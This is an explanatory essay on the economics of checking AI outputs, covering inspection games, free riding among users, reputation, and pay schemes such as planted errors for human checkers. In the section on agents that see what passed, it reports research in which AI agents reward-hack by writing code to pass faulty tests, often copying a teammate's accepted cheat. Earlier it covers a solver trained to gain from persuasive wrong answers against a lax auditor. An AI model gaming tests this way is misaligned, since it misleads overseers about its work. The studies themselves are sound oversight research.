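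The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. Economists had already studied similar commitments in contracts. Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification considers agreements in which one side has private information that the other can verify only at a cost, as when a lender cannot see what a borrower has earned. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended this work to insurance and redistribution in 1989. Agarwal and colleagues cite both papers for the conditions under which audits should be random and should depend on what the other side reports. For instance, an insurer has more reason to audit large claims than small ones, because policyholders gain more by exaggerating.

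If the firm cannot afford enough checks to deter carelessness all the time, it may do better to concentrate them. Suppose it can afford to check only 5% of briefs. Spreading these checks evenly would not deter the supplier, because carelessness saves 2 dollars and the expected penalty is only 1. But the firm could choose half the weeks at random, announce at the start of each that it will check just over 10% of briefs, and check none in the other weeks. The supplier would then be careful about half the time, for almost the same money. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why police forces have intermittent bursts of intense surveillance. It shows that such crackdowns can be optimal for a variety of police objectives, and Belgian police data on traffic enforcement support some of the theory's implications.

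### Which AI errors respond to checking

An AI model with fixed weights has the same error rate on a task, say 0.5%, whether people check every answer or none. The rules for a single checker then apply, and random audits are useful only for finding errors and estimating the error rate. But checking can affect how many errors the outputs contain when a vendor chooses which model to run, when a person decides whether to check AI work before handing it in, and when a developer trains a model on graded answers.

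A vendor can save money by switching to a cheaper model, and customers who never check may not notice. Each customer may also leave the checking to others, which lowers the vendor's risk of being caught. Customers can check the vendor's accuracy claims as well as the answers. In Sadakane and Tam's model, the best vendors would make precise claims that are true, and the worst would copy them. Vendors in the middle would make vague but true claims, for fear of being caught exaggerating. Customers would check some of the precise claims at random and not check the vague ones.

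A person who hands in AI work is in much the same position as the careless supplier, but is much harder to deter because carelessness seldom leads to an error. Suppose 2% of an analyst's AI-drafted briefs contain an error, a half-hour check would find every error, and the analyst's manager reviews one brief in ten. An analyst who skips the check has a 0.2% chance per brief of getting caught, so the penalty would have to be equivalent to more than 250 hours of the analyst's time, or about six weeks of work. Few employers could impose that for one wrong figure. Even if the manager reviewed every brief, the penalty would have to be equivalent to 25 hours. If the manager could instead see whether the analyst had opened the filings, reviewing one brief in ten would deter skipping with a penalty equivalent to just over five hours.

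### Training a model against an auditor

Developers can build rewards and penalties into a model's training. Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton University analyse the case where the checker is also a model in training. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send each answer for review. Training rewards the solver for answers that pass and penalises it for answers found wrong in review. The researchers also assume that the solver gets some extra reward for persuasive wrong answers, because people who grade answers sometimes prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance.

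The equilibrium has the same form as in the inspection game. The auditor reviews a share *g* / *F* of answers, where *g* is the extra reward for a persuasive wrong answer and *F* is the gap between the solver's rewards for passing and for getting caught. If *r* is the auditor's reward for catching a wrong answer, *k* the cost of a review and *b* the penalty for a false alarm, the share of wrong answers is

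(*k* + *b*) / (*r* + *b*)

Without a penalty for false alarms, the solver's error rate is *k* / *r*. With *k* at 5 and *r* at 500, that is 1%. If the auditor loses 50 for each false alarm, the rate rises to 10%, because a review is then worth the risk only if errors are more common.

Training may never reach this equilibrium, or may not stay there. Suppose, in the example with the briefs, that the error rate drops to 0.5%. A check now costs 5 dollars and saves 2.50 on average, so the firm checks less. The supplier then gains by being careless, the error rate climbs past 1%, and the firm checks more. The supplier becomes careful again, and the cycle repeats. At the equilibrium, neither side loses anything by changing its behavior, so neither has a reason to correct a drift. Rauhut and Junker's simulations show the same cycling when the simulated players respond only to their past experience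 and make no random mistakes. For models that learn gradually, Agarwal and colleagues point to mathematical results showing that common learning methods can circle a mixed equilibrium without settling on it.

Their solution is to keep changing the rewards during training. They tested it on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters that is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote one test meant to make a faulty program fail or declined to write one. A separate algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards, tracking which had recently led to good results. It scored an error that the auditor missed as the worst outcome and ranked a refusal above a wrong answer.

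During training, the share of the solver's responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on problems held out from training. The final share was 52% lower than with the best alternative; solvers trained with fixed rewards or trained alone ended at about 60%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the share was 56.8%, which was 32% lower than the 84% for the solver trained on simple fixed rewards.

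Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with simple fixed rewards. The problems it declined did tend to be harder. When the researchers forced it to attempt the held-out problems it had declined, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% when it had to answer every problem. Each method had only one full training run, so it is unclear how much of the difference was luck.

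In one of the runs with fixed rewards, checking almost disappeared. Partway through training, the auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little to gain from looking for errors. That can only be part of the explanation, because about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end of training. The rewards also penalised the auditor heavily for tests that were invalid or that rejected correct code, so declining may have been the safer choice for a weak auditor.

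Agarwal and colleagues also propose a form of commitment for answers that nobody can test automatically. The auditor sends every answer it flags as wrong to a more reliable judge, such as a person. The judge also reviews a random share of the rest, chosen after the solver and auditor have finished, so the auditor cannot hide the solver's errors by flagging nothing. A developer can write the review rate into the training software, which makes this commitment easier to keep than the firm's. Random review works only if the expected penalty exceeds what the solver gains from a wrong answer, and the researchers have not tested the proposal in training.

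### Agents that see what passed

A model's errors can change in response to checking even without further training, if the model has information about how the checks work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told the agents not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. The models' weights never changed across the 17 experiments, which involved about 20,000 agents.

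Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. When agents worked in teams and could see that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated. Agents who had seen no other work also cheated more when told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted (30 of 68, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this).

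The inspection game roughly predicts this. An accepted cheat is evidence that the check does not catch cheating, so the expected penalty is close to zero. But in one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. These agents had little to lose by cheating, since an honest solution would also fail the faulty test. They had also just seen working code that passed it, and Vaid suggests that this may have mattered as much as the apparent permission to cheat.

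When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It is therefore unclear how much the agents were weighing gains against penalties, as the supplier does, and how much they were imitating what they saw. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents do not see cheats that appear to have succeeded.

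## Who checks when many people rely on the same outputs?

In the inspection game, one firm buys the briefs and decides whether to check them, but many AI outputs have more than one user. Ten teams may work from the same AI-written summary of a new regulation, and millions of people may read the same answer above their search results. If users share what they find, one check is enough for all of them, but each would rather someone else did the checking.

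### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analysed a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts has to give something up. Psychologists had already seen something similar in emergencies, where bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

Suppose the summary has a 5% chance of containing an error that would waste 50 hours of each team's time. An unchecked summary then wastes 2.5 hours per team on average. Suppose also that a check takes half an hour and always finds the error. A team working alone would check, because checking takes a fifth of the time it saves on average.

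Now suppose that *N* teams decide separately, and each skips the check with probability *s*. A team that checks pays *k*. A team that skips pays nothing if another team checks, but has an expected loss of *u* if none of the other *N* − 1 teams does. In equilibrium both options must work out equally well:

*k* = *u* × *s*^(*N* − 1)

Solving for *s* gives the chance that nobody checks:

*s*^*N* = (*k* / *u*)^(*N* / (*N* − 1))

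The table gives the results when *k* / *u* is 0.2, as in the example.

| Teams | Chance that a given team checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% |

The average number of checks hardly changes as the group grows, but the chance that nobody checks rises toward 20%. Free riding also saves the teams no time, since each loses half an hour per summary on average, the same as if it always checked. Ten teams together lose five hours per summary, when a single check would take half an hour.

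A more accurate AI does not necessarily mean that fewer errors escape. In this example, a single team's stopping rate is 1%. With two teams, errors escape in 0.2% of summaries when the AI's error rate is 5%, in 0.5% when it is 2%, and in 1% when it is 1%. With a hundred teams, the escape rate is about 1% at all three AI error rates.

Below the stopping rate, nobody checks, as with the five colleagues who shared a brief. This is true however large the total loss becomes. If a million people read an answer and lose an average of one minute each, they lose more than 16,000 hours in total, but no reader would spend half an hour to prevent it.

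### Who volunteers in practice

The game also has equilibria in which one team always checks and the others never do. The teams waste no effort this way, but they need some way to settle on who checks. Ten teams in one company can simply agree, which isn't possible for a million strangers.

Groups sometimes get a volunteer without their members talking to each other. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) had 328 students in Mannheim each decide once, for real money, whether to volunteer. When volunteering cost half of what it gained each player, 39% of students in pairs and 72% in groups of five did not volunteer. Game theory predicts 50% and 84%. At the observed rates, nobody would volunteer in about 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, against predictions of 25% and 42%.

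The theory's predictions are much less accurate when players' costs differ. In one version of the game, volunteering cost one player 10 points and the other 50. In the equilibrium with random choices, the player with the low cost oddly volunteers less often, 50% of the time against 90%. In the experiment, 95% of players with the low cost volunteered and only 19% of those with the high cost did. Most players apparently expected the one with the lower cost to volunteer.

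That suggests a shared contract will usually get checked if one of its readers is a lawyer. Small differences in cost help less. In groups of five where volunteering cost one player 40 and the others 50, only 30% of the lower-cost players volunteered, compared with 56% of the others.

Large groups may also be more likely to include someone who checks than the basic theory suggests. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that people have some dislike of unknown odds, such as not knowing how likely others are to act. Under this assumption, the chance that somebody volunteers may fall at first as the group grows, but it reaches certainty in larger groups because some people always volunteer. This could explain why a few enthusiasts check public information without being paid. The result holds only if the check is worth making for one person alone, which is often untrue of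 AI answers that each reader uses once.

### Learning from other people's checks

In the models discussed so far, users always hear about each other's findings. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) lets the chance of this vary. In its model, a sender publishes evidence about a product, and each person deciding whether to accept it can pay to learn the truth. Those with the lowest costs check. When findings are more likely to reach everyone, each person has less reason to check. People may then know less overall and still be better off, because they spend less on checking. A drop in checking therefore doesn't by itself show that free riding has done harm.

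In their model, making checks easier can also do harm, because a sender that expects people to check for themselves may publish less evidence. Under some conditions, more people check but everyone ends up less well informed, on average, and worse off. An AI vendor might similarly put less effort into showing sources once its customers have good checking tools.

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) assumes, conversely, that checking is more rewarding when one's contacts also check. Each person's effort equals a basic level plus a fraction of their contacts' effort. If that fraction is a half and everyone is alike, each person's effort is twice the basic level. More AI content, or worse AI content, reduces checking in this model because the paper assumes that it makes checking harder. Either assumption about how people affect each other is plausible, depending on the setting. Colleagues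 can rely on one person's check of a figure in a report, which encourages free riding, but they may also copy one another's habit of asking for sources.

People can also learn from what others do without hearing what they found. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) considers firms that use machines of the same design and decide in turn whether to replace them. Each firm sees the earlier decisions, and if enough of them agree, later firms follow regardless of their own experience. A test can prove that the design is faulty, but a test that finds nothing makes firms more confident in it. In one example, making tests available raises the chance that firms settle on keeping a faulty design from about 8% to 14%. Tests still make the final decision more accurate on average if the design is equally likely to be sound or faulty. With other numbers, they also reduce the chance of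 keeping a faulty design.

### Relying on a reputation

Most users of an AI system never see individual checks, but they can rely on its reputation. That reputation stays accurate only if somebody keeps checking its outputs, yet the more accurate it is, the less reason anyone has to check. Grossman and Stiglitz made a similar argument about prices in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980).

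In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the return on the risky asset is unpredictable, and traders can learn the other part by paying a cost *c*. Those who pay buy when the news is good and sell when it is bad, which moves the price. The others see only the price and try to infer the news from it, but they cannot do this perfectly because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price.

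If supply did not vary, traders could infer from the price everything known to those who paid for information. Each paying trader could then stop paying and do just as well, so they would all stop. But the price would then reveal nothing, and if information was cheap enough, a trader who paid for it could beat the market. No number of paying traders is stable, so the market has no equilibrium.

When supply does vary, the price settles where it hides just enough to repay traders for what they spend on information. The share of the news that it reveals, measured by the squared correlation between the two, is

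1 − (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

Here *a* is how strongly traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the part of the return they can learn divided by the variance of the part they cannot. If *n* is 1 and *a* × *c* is 0.05, the price reveals 89% of the news. Halving *c*, the cost of information, raises this to 95%.

The amount of random variation in supply does not appear in the formula. When supply varies more, traders can infer less from the price, so more of them pay for information, and the two effects cancel out. Similarly, in the inspection game, a heavier penalty changes how much the firm checks but not how many errors the supplier makes.

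An AI system's public reputation for reliability is like the market price, and users who test the system are like the traders who pay for information. If the reputation were always exactly right, no user would gain by testing. But if nobody tested, the reputation would not change when a vendor switched to a cheaper model. The reputation can therefore be only roughly right, with enough mistakes to make testing worthwhile for some users.

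An AI system's reputation is likely to be less accurate than a market price would be if information were equally hard to get. A trader with better information profits at the expense of traders without it, and can earn more by investing more, while most users who discover that an AI system is unreliable only avoid a loss of their own. Trading also moves the price even if the trader would rather keep the information private, but a user who corrects an error without telling anyone doesn't change the system's reputation.

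Some users and firms have more to gain from checking. A rival vendor may win customers by exposing errors, and a testing company can sell its results. A firm that uses an AI system heavily can also spread the time spent on testing over many outputs. The 352 audits described earlier would take one analyst 135 hours, which is about five seconds per draft for a firm with 100,000 similar drafts.

Grossman and Stiglitz address only how much information people will pay for, not whether society would gain from more informative prices.

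### When models learn from their users

Reputation, which is about how reliable a model is, has the same problem as the model's own knowledge, because models learn from text by people who could have asked a model instead. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying other people takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads until the copied knowledge is so out of date that copiers do no better than learners.

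Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it yourself takes effort worth 0.1. People who do so are left with 0.9. Others ask the model, which takes no effort, and more of them do so until its accuracy falls to 90%. At that point both groups average 0.9, and nobody is better off than before the model existed.

Le also models how knowledge passes from one model to the next. Let *f* be the chance that fresh human writing supplies a given fact to each new model, and *h* the chance that the fact has changed since the last one. If models copy everything else perfectly, the share of facts that they get right settles at

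*f* / (1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *h*))

If 5% of facts change between one model and the next, fresh writing that covers 10% of facts keeps the models correct on 69% of facts. Covering 30% raises this to 90%.

Le tested this part of the theory by training small language models in succession on 2,000 fictional facts. As the facts changed faster, accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common. For the less common facts, the theory's predictions were within three percentage points on average. Le did not test the part about how people choose between asking the model and finding out for themselves. In the theory, people who check the model's answers and find out for themselves when an answer fails can do better than people who only ask or only find out for themselves.

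### More to read than anyone can check

The cost of a check has been fixed so far, but it can rise when there is more to check, because time spent on one output can't be spent on another. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models what happens when AI makes research papers easier to write but no quicker to check.

Each author has a reputation *r*, which is the chance that a paper of theirs is correct. A reader gains *V* from using a correct result and loses *D* from using a wrong one. Ignoring a paper is worth nothing. Trusting it is worth *r* × *V* − (1 − *r*) × *D* on average, and checking it first is worth *r* × *V* − *k*. Comparing these gives the best way to treat each paper:

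- Ignore it if *r* is below *k* / *V*.
- Check it if *r* is between *k* / *V* and 1 − *k* / *D*.
- Trust it if *r* is above 1 − *k* / *D*.

The upper limit is again the stopping rate, since readers trust an author whose error rate is below *k* / *D*. The lower limit is new, and it exists because some papers are so unlikely to be correct that checking them isn't worth the time.

Readers have a fixed total amount of attention, and *k* is the value of the attention that one check uses. Authors gain a little from every paper, even one that nobody reads, so they write more as writing gets easier. When there are more papers for the same amount of attention, *k* rises and the range of reputations that readers check narrows from both ends.

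The table shows the size of this effect under Kuhle's illustrative assumptions that a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good and that reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At the starting cost of writing, readers have just enough attention to check everything.

| Cost of writing | Papers written, relative to start | Reputations that readers check | Share of papers checked |
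|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | All | 100% |
| One half | 1.9 | 35% to 82% | 52% |
| One tenth | 9 | 61% to 70% | 11% |
| One hundredth | 89 | 66% to 67% | 1% |

Readers check the same number of papers in every row. As the effort needed to write a paper approaches zero, so does the share of papers they check, and they use a paper only if its author's reputation is above *D* / (*V* + *D*), or 67% here. Readers then stop scrutinizing established authors and give unknown authors no chance to prove themselves.

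Kuhle also applies the model to journals, which can reject a paper without review, send it to referees, or accept it largely on the author's name. An experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, which Kuhle cites, suggests that names matter a good deal. When a paper carried only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejection. The figure rose to 48% with no names on the paper, and to 65% with only the junior co-author's name.

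The result reverses if checking gets easier faster than writing does. Suppose readers start with half the attention they need to check everything. If the effort of writing a paper then halves and the attention needed to check one falls to a quarter of what it was, they can check every paper. Only the ratio of writing effort to checking effort matters, so easier writing alone does not imply that checking will disappear. Kuhle also considers AI summaries and AI referees, whose usefulness depends on whether their errors are independent.

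In the model, authors choose how many papers to write but not how careful to be, and their reputations never change. But as in the inspection game, an author whom nobody checks may become less careful, and readers would rely on an outdated reputation until they noticed and started checking again. Checking might therefore not fall as far as the model predicts.

### Checking as a limit on growth

Catalini and colleagues extend the idea of scarce attention to the whole economy. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task *i* is *i* / *C*, where *C* combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. Firms automate a task when this cost is below the wage *w*, so as *C* grows, agents take over a larger share of tasks, and eventually all of them.

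The cost of verifying a task is

*w* × *t* / *E*

Here *t* is how long the true result takes to become clear, and *E* is the verifier's experience. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, but an investor in start-ups may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. A firm verifies a task only if verification costs less than a budget *B*. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone".

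Only verified work counts as productive. If *v* is the share of tasks that are both worth automating and affordable to verify, and *A* is the total amount of agent labour, then *v* × *A* adds to output. The rest does harm in proportion to

(1 − *τ*) × (1 − *v*) × *A*

where *τ* measures how closely the agents' aims match what people want.

Experience also declines as automation spreads. People gain it through routine work or deliberate practice, and lose a fraction of it each year. In the long run, it is proportional to the total time they spend on both. If routine work falls from half of people's time to a tenth, and nobody practises instead, experience eventually falls to a fifth of its former level. At a constant wage, every verification then costs five times as much. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" and cites evidence of falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations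 exposed to AI. The remaining experts also produce records of their judgements, which developers can use to automate more of their work.

The argument that verification limits growth depends heavily on the assumption that unverified work produces nothing. By the basic rule, a brief with a 0.5% chance of error may be well worth using unchecked, but in the model it would produce nothing, however likely it was to be correct. The paper also treats any check that a machine can run, such as a software test, as part of doing the task, so verification by definition covers only the checks that still need people.

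Even on these assumptions, the limit is not absolute. The model combines measurable work, *M*, with human steering and verification, *H*, to give effective labour:

*H*^(1 − *α*) × *M*^*α*

If *α* is a half and agents do almost all measurable work, a hundredfold increase in agent labour raises effective labour tenfold, provided that the verified share and *H* stay the same. In this case, human time slows growth but doesn't stop it. Effective labour would have a strict limit only if the verified share shrank towards zero, which could happen if experience disappeared and nobody replaced it.

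Nobody has yet fitted the model to data. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and its graphs are illustrations. It describes ways in which checking could become scarce, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen or how much output would be lost. A good first step would be to measure how verification costs change as AI improves, since the conclusion depends on those costs falling more slowly than the cost of automation.

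Firms can also verify too much, even when their agents pursue the wrong goals. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners choose how much AI capacity to buy and how much to spend on checks such as hidden software tests. If firms face no common risk, society would gain from slightly less verification than owners choose. With a common risk, verification also makes losses less likely. But society would also gain if owners moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Whether firms verify too little therefore depends partly on what they would otherwise do with the money.

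### When everyone else has stopped checking

A person who still checks may find it hard to keep up with people who don't. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) examines the combined effect of such individual choices. The paper describes five ways of using AI: reconstructing every argument oneself, auditing, joint drafting, checking only when the stakes are high, and accepting outputs by default. Users switch between them as their trust, the errors they notice and the effort of checking change. Those who care most about how much work they produce tend to settle on accepting outputs by default, because errors in fluent answers take longer to discover.

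Hila treats the choice between responsible use and maximum delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody delegated. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, where a person would check if they were sure nobody else would.

The prisoner's dilemma fits cases where people check their own AI drafts and others also rely on them. Suppose two analysts use each other's briefs, and checking a brief takes its author 30 minutes but saves each analyst 20. If both check, each gains 10 minutes. If only one checks, that analyst loses 10 minutes and the other gains 20. Each does better by skipping the check whatever the other does, so both skip it and gain nothing.

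Hila argues that a population can become locked in to delegation. The benefit of delegating, when a share *x* of people do it, is the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus a gain from working the same way as others:

*P*(*x*) / *C* + *r* × *x*

*P* eventually falls as *x* rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them. *C* is the effort, and *r* is the strength of the gain from working alike.

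Suppose quality per unit of effort is always 8 for people who check, but falls from 12 to 6 for people who delegate as delegation spreads from no one to everyone, and *r* is 3 for both groups. When everyone checks, each person gets 8 + 3, or 11. The first person to delegate gets 12. When everyone delegates, each person gets 6 + 3, or 9, but the only person to go back to checking would get 8. If quality falls steadily, delegating is better by one unit at every stage, although everyone ends up two units worse off than when everyone checked.

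Lock-in is only one of the outcomes Hila considers plausible. A minority of users who value accuracy or understanding might keep checking, particularly if colleagues discuss what they expect of one another. Institutions might also change the incentives with rules on disclosure and audits.

The paper has no data or simulations, and it assumes the payoffs that produce the dilemma. Its case for lock-in depends on quality falling as more people delegate. The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose between the two tests described earlier, but those tests measured the AI alone, not the work people produce with it. A better test would track the error rate in finished work as delegation spreads, and compare places where people rely on one another's drafts with places where they mostly use their own.

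## What does it take to keep a hired checker attentive?

Firms often pay one person to check AI outputs that other people will use. The employer usually cannot see how carefully the checker looks, and the obvious remedy for this moral hazard is to pay for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI gets better, a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

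### Paying for correct outputs

Suppose a careful check takes effort worth 1 dollar to the worker and always finds an error if there is one. The firm pays a bonus, *b*, for every output that turns out to be correct. A worker who checks earns *b* on every item, less 1 dollar of effort. A worker who passes everything on unread still earns *b* whenever the AI was right, and misses out only when it was wrong. Checking is therefore worth the effort only if

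*q* × *b* ≥ 1

The bonus has to be at least 10 dollars per item when the AI's error rate is 10%, 100 dollars when it is 1%, and 1,000 dollars when it is 0.1%. Nearly all of this money rewards the worker for answers that the AI got right anyway. At an error rate of 1%, a worker who reads nothing earns 99 dollars per item on average. A careful worker earns 100 dollars but spends 1 dollar's worth of effort, and so ends up with the same amount.

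Economists use "rent" to mean pay beyond what a worker needs to cover the effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same effect in investment projects where people and AI do different tasks. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks, so the firm has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

The bonus equals the effort of a check divided by the error rate, so easier checks save the firm far more than they save the worker. At an error rate of 1%, a tool that halves the effort from $1 to 50 cents saves the worker 50 cents per item and lowers the firm's bonus from $100 to $50. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

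Some workers will check without a bonus because they care about the work. If letting an error through felt as bad as losing 50 dollars, a worker would check without a bonus until the error rate fell below 2%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the firm would still have to add a bonus of 950 dollars per item.

The bonus needed also depends on the error rate the worker expects. Someone who thinks the rate is 10% when it is really 1% will check for a bonus of 10 dollars. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misjudgements affect workers' effort as AI improves, and therefore whether a better AI leads to better results.

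### Spot checks and other pay rules

The firm usually does not know which outputs are correct, so it might review a random sample and pay only for the reviewed outputs that are right. Suppose it reviews one in ten when the error rate is 1%. A worker who skips a check now has only a one in 1,000 chance of losing a bonus, so the bonus has to be 1,000 dollars. The firm pays it on a tenth of the items, which still comes to an average of 100 dollars per item, plus the cost of the reviews.

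Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, the worker chooses an amount of effort, *e*. More effort raises the catch probability *d*(*e*), but by less and less, and each extra unit of effort is at least as hard as the last. The share of correct outputs is

1 − *q* × (1 − *d*(*e*))

When *q* is small, extra effort barely changes this share, so the worker will make that effort only if pay rises very steeply with accuracy. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the average payment per item must be at least *C* / *q*, where *C* is a constant that depends on how much effort the firm wants. This minimum applies to bonuses for each correct item and to random spot checks. It also applies to test questions with known answers, if the AI is as accurate on them as on everything else.

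A firm could instead use a curved pay rule that is almost flat at low accuracy and steep near 100%. Yin and colleagues prove that the average payment must still grow without limit as errors become rarer. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, it must be at least

*C* × ln(1 / *q*)

The slope of the pay rule at each level of accuracy must be at least *C* divided by the share of outputs that are still wrong, and adding up these slopes gives the logarithm. The resulting minimum rises much more slowly than 1 / *q*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1 / *q* grows a hundredfold but ln(1 / *q*) only triples.

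The proof assumes one pay rule must work at every error rate. A firm that knows the current error rate can pay much less by rewarding only perfect batches. At an error rate of 1%, it could pay 160 dollars for each batch of 100 items that are all correct. A worker who checks everything earns 160 dollars for effort worth 100 dollars, a net gain of 60 dollars. A worker who checks nothing has a 37% chance of a perfect batch, for an expected gain of about 59 dollars. Careful checking is therefore slightly better for the worker, and it costs the firm 1.60 dollars per item instead of 100.

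Under this arrangement, the firm has to find out whether all 100 outputs in a batch are correct before it can pay the bonus. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, a worker who checks nothing will produce a perfect batch 90% of the time, so the firm has to rewrite the contract with batches of about 1,000 and a bonus of about $1,600. Even a worker who checks every output but misses one error in five would then lose the bonus on 18% of batches.

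### If the firm could fine workers

These results also assume that the firm can withhold a bonus but cannot take money from the worker, a condition economists call limited liability. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026), a more general model of how AI affects pay and job design, makes the same assumption.

A firm that can fine workers for missed errors doesn't need high pay to keep them attentive. Suppose 1% of items contain an error, and the firm pays 1 dollar per item and fines the worker 100 dollars for each error that gets through. Skipping a check saves the worker 1 dollar of effort but adds an expected fine of 1 dollar. A worker who catches every error never pays a fine, so checking costs the firm only 1 dollar per item. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine has to be 1,000 dollars, but the wage stays at 1 dollar.

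The difficulty is now the size of the penalty, as it was for the manager in the inspection game who reviewed one brief in ten. Even careful workers miss some errors. If they catch 80% of errors and 0.1% of items contain one, the fine has to be 1,250 dollars. A careful worker would pay it about once every 5,000 items, or 25 cents per item on average. The firm could make up for this by raising the wage to 1.25 dollars per item, but few people would want a job in which one honest mistake cost them the wages from 1,000 items.

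Firing a checker works like a fine of at most what the checker would lose by changing jobs. It is most effective when the job pays well, but then the firm spends about as much as before.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a way to keep pay low without fines. The firm plants known errors, called sentinel tasks, in the work and pays the worker for each one caught. Suppose 2% of items contain a planted error and each catch earns 50 dollars. A worker who checks carefully then earns an average of 1 dollar per item, which just covers the 1 dollar of effort, whether the AI's own error rate is 10% or 0.1%. If the worker cannot tell planted errors from real ones, careful checking catches both.

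In the full model, where *ρ* is the share of items with a planted error and the worker doesn't mind risk, the worker keeps adding effort until

*ρ* × *b* × *d*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The left side is the extra bonus from a little more effort, and the right side is the burden of that effort on the worker. The AI's error rate appears on neither side.

The firm also has to pay for creating the planted errors and for the time workers spend on them. At an AI error rate of 0.1%, a worker would see 20 planted errors for every real one.

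Yin and colleagues tested the method with simulated workers who labeled data for statistical estimates. For the same precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on a political survey and about 70% less on a set of protein data. But in the main tests, the workers responded to the bonus exactly as the theory predicts. In another test, they made only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort, and the method still did better than the alternatives.

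The model leaves out false alarms, in which a worker replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In a task with yes-or-no answers, a real worker could collect every bonus by reversing every AI answer without looking. The firm would therefore also need to include answers it knows to be right and penalise workers who change them.

Planted errors also have to look like real ones. Suppose workers recognise half of the planted errors at a glance. Only about 1% of the remaining items then contain a planted error, so carefully checking one of them earns about 50 cents on average and is no longer worth the effort. Raising the bonus to 99 dollars restores the incentive but doubles expected pay to about 2 dollars per item. If workers recognise every planted error, no bonus will make them check the rest.

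One way to avoid this is to reuse mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These look natural, but the firm needs a stock of them, and an old model's mistakes may not resemble a new model's. The firm can also alter correct answers, which is easier on a large scale but more likely to leave signs that the error was planted. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two. They also argue that realism matters less in work like proofreading, where finding an error takes much longer than fixing it. A planted error there can be easier to fix than a real one, as long as the worker has to read carefully to find it.

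### Planted threats at airports

The idea of planting errors to keep people alert predates airport security screening, according to Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*. They cite a 1964 work by Broadbent that discusses the efficiency of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use the technique widely because their screeners almost never see a real bomb.

The airport software, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener inspects the scan again without the added image. The software records the share of planted threats that each screener catches. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports also reward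 or penalise screeners according to their scores.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It found that a score based on about 100 planted threats was reliable enough for a first impression, provided that the threats were not too easy. With that many threats, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance. Because the software added threats to 2.9% of bags, a screener has to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 threats.

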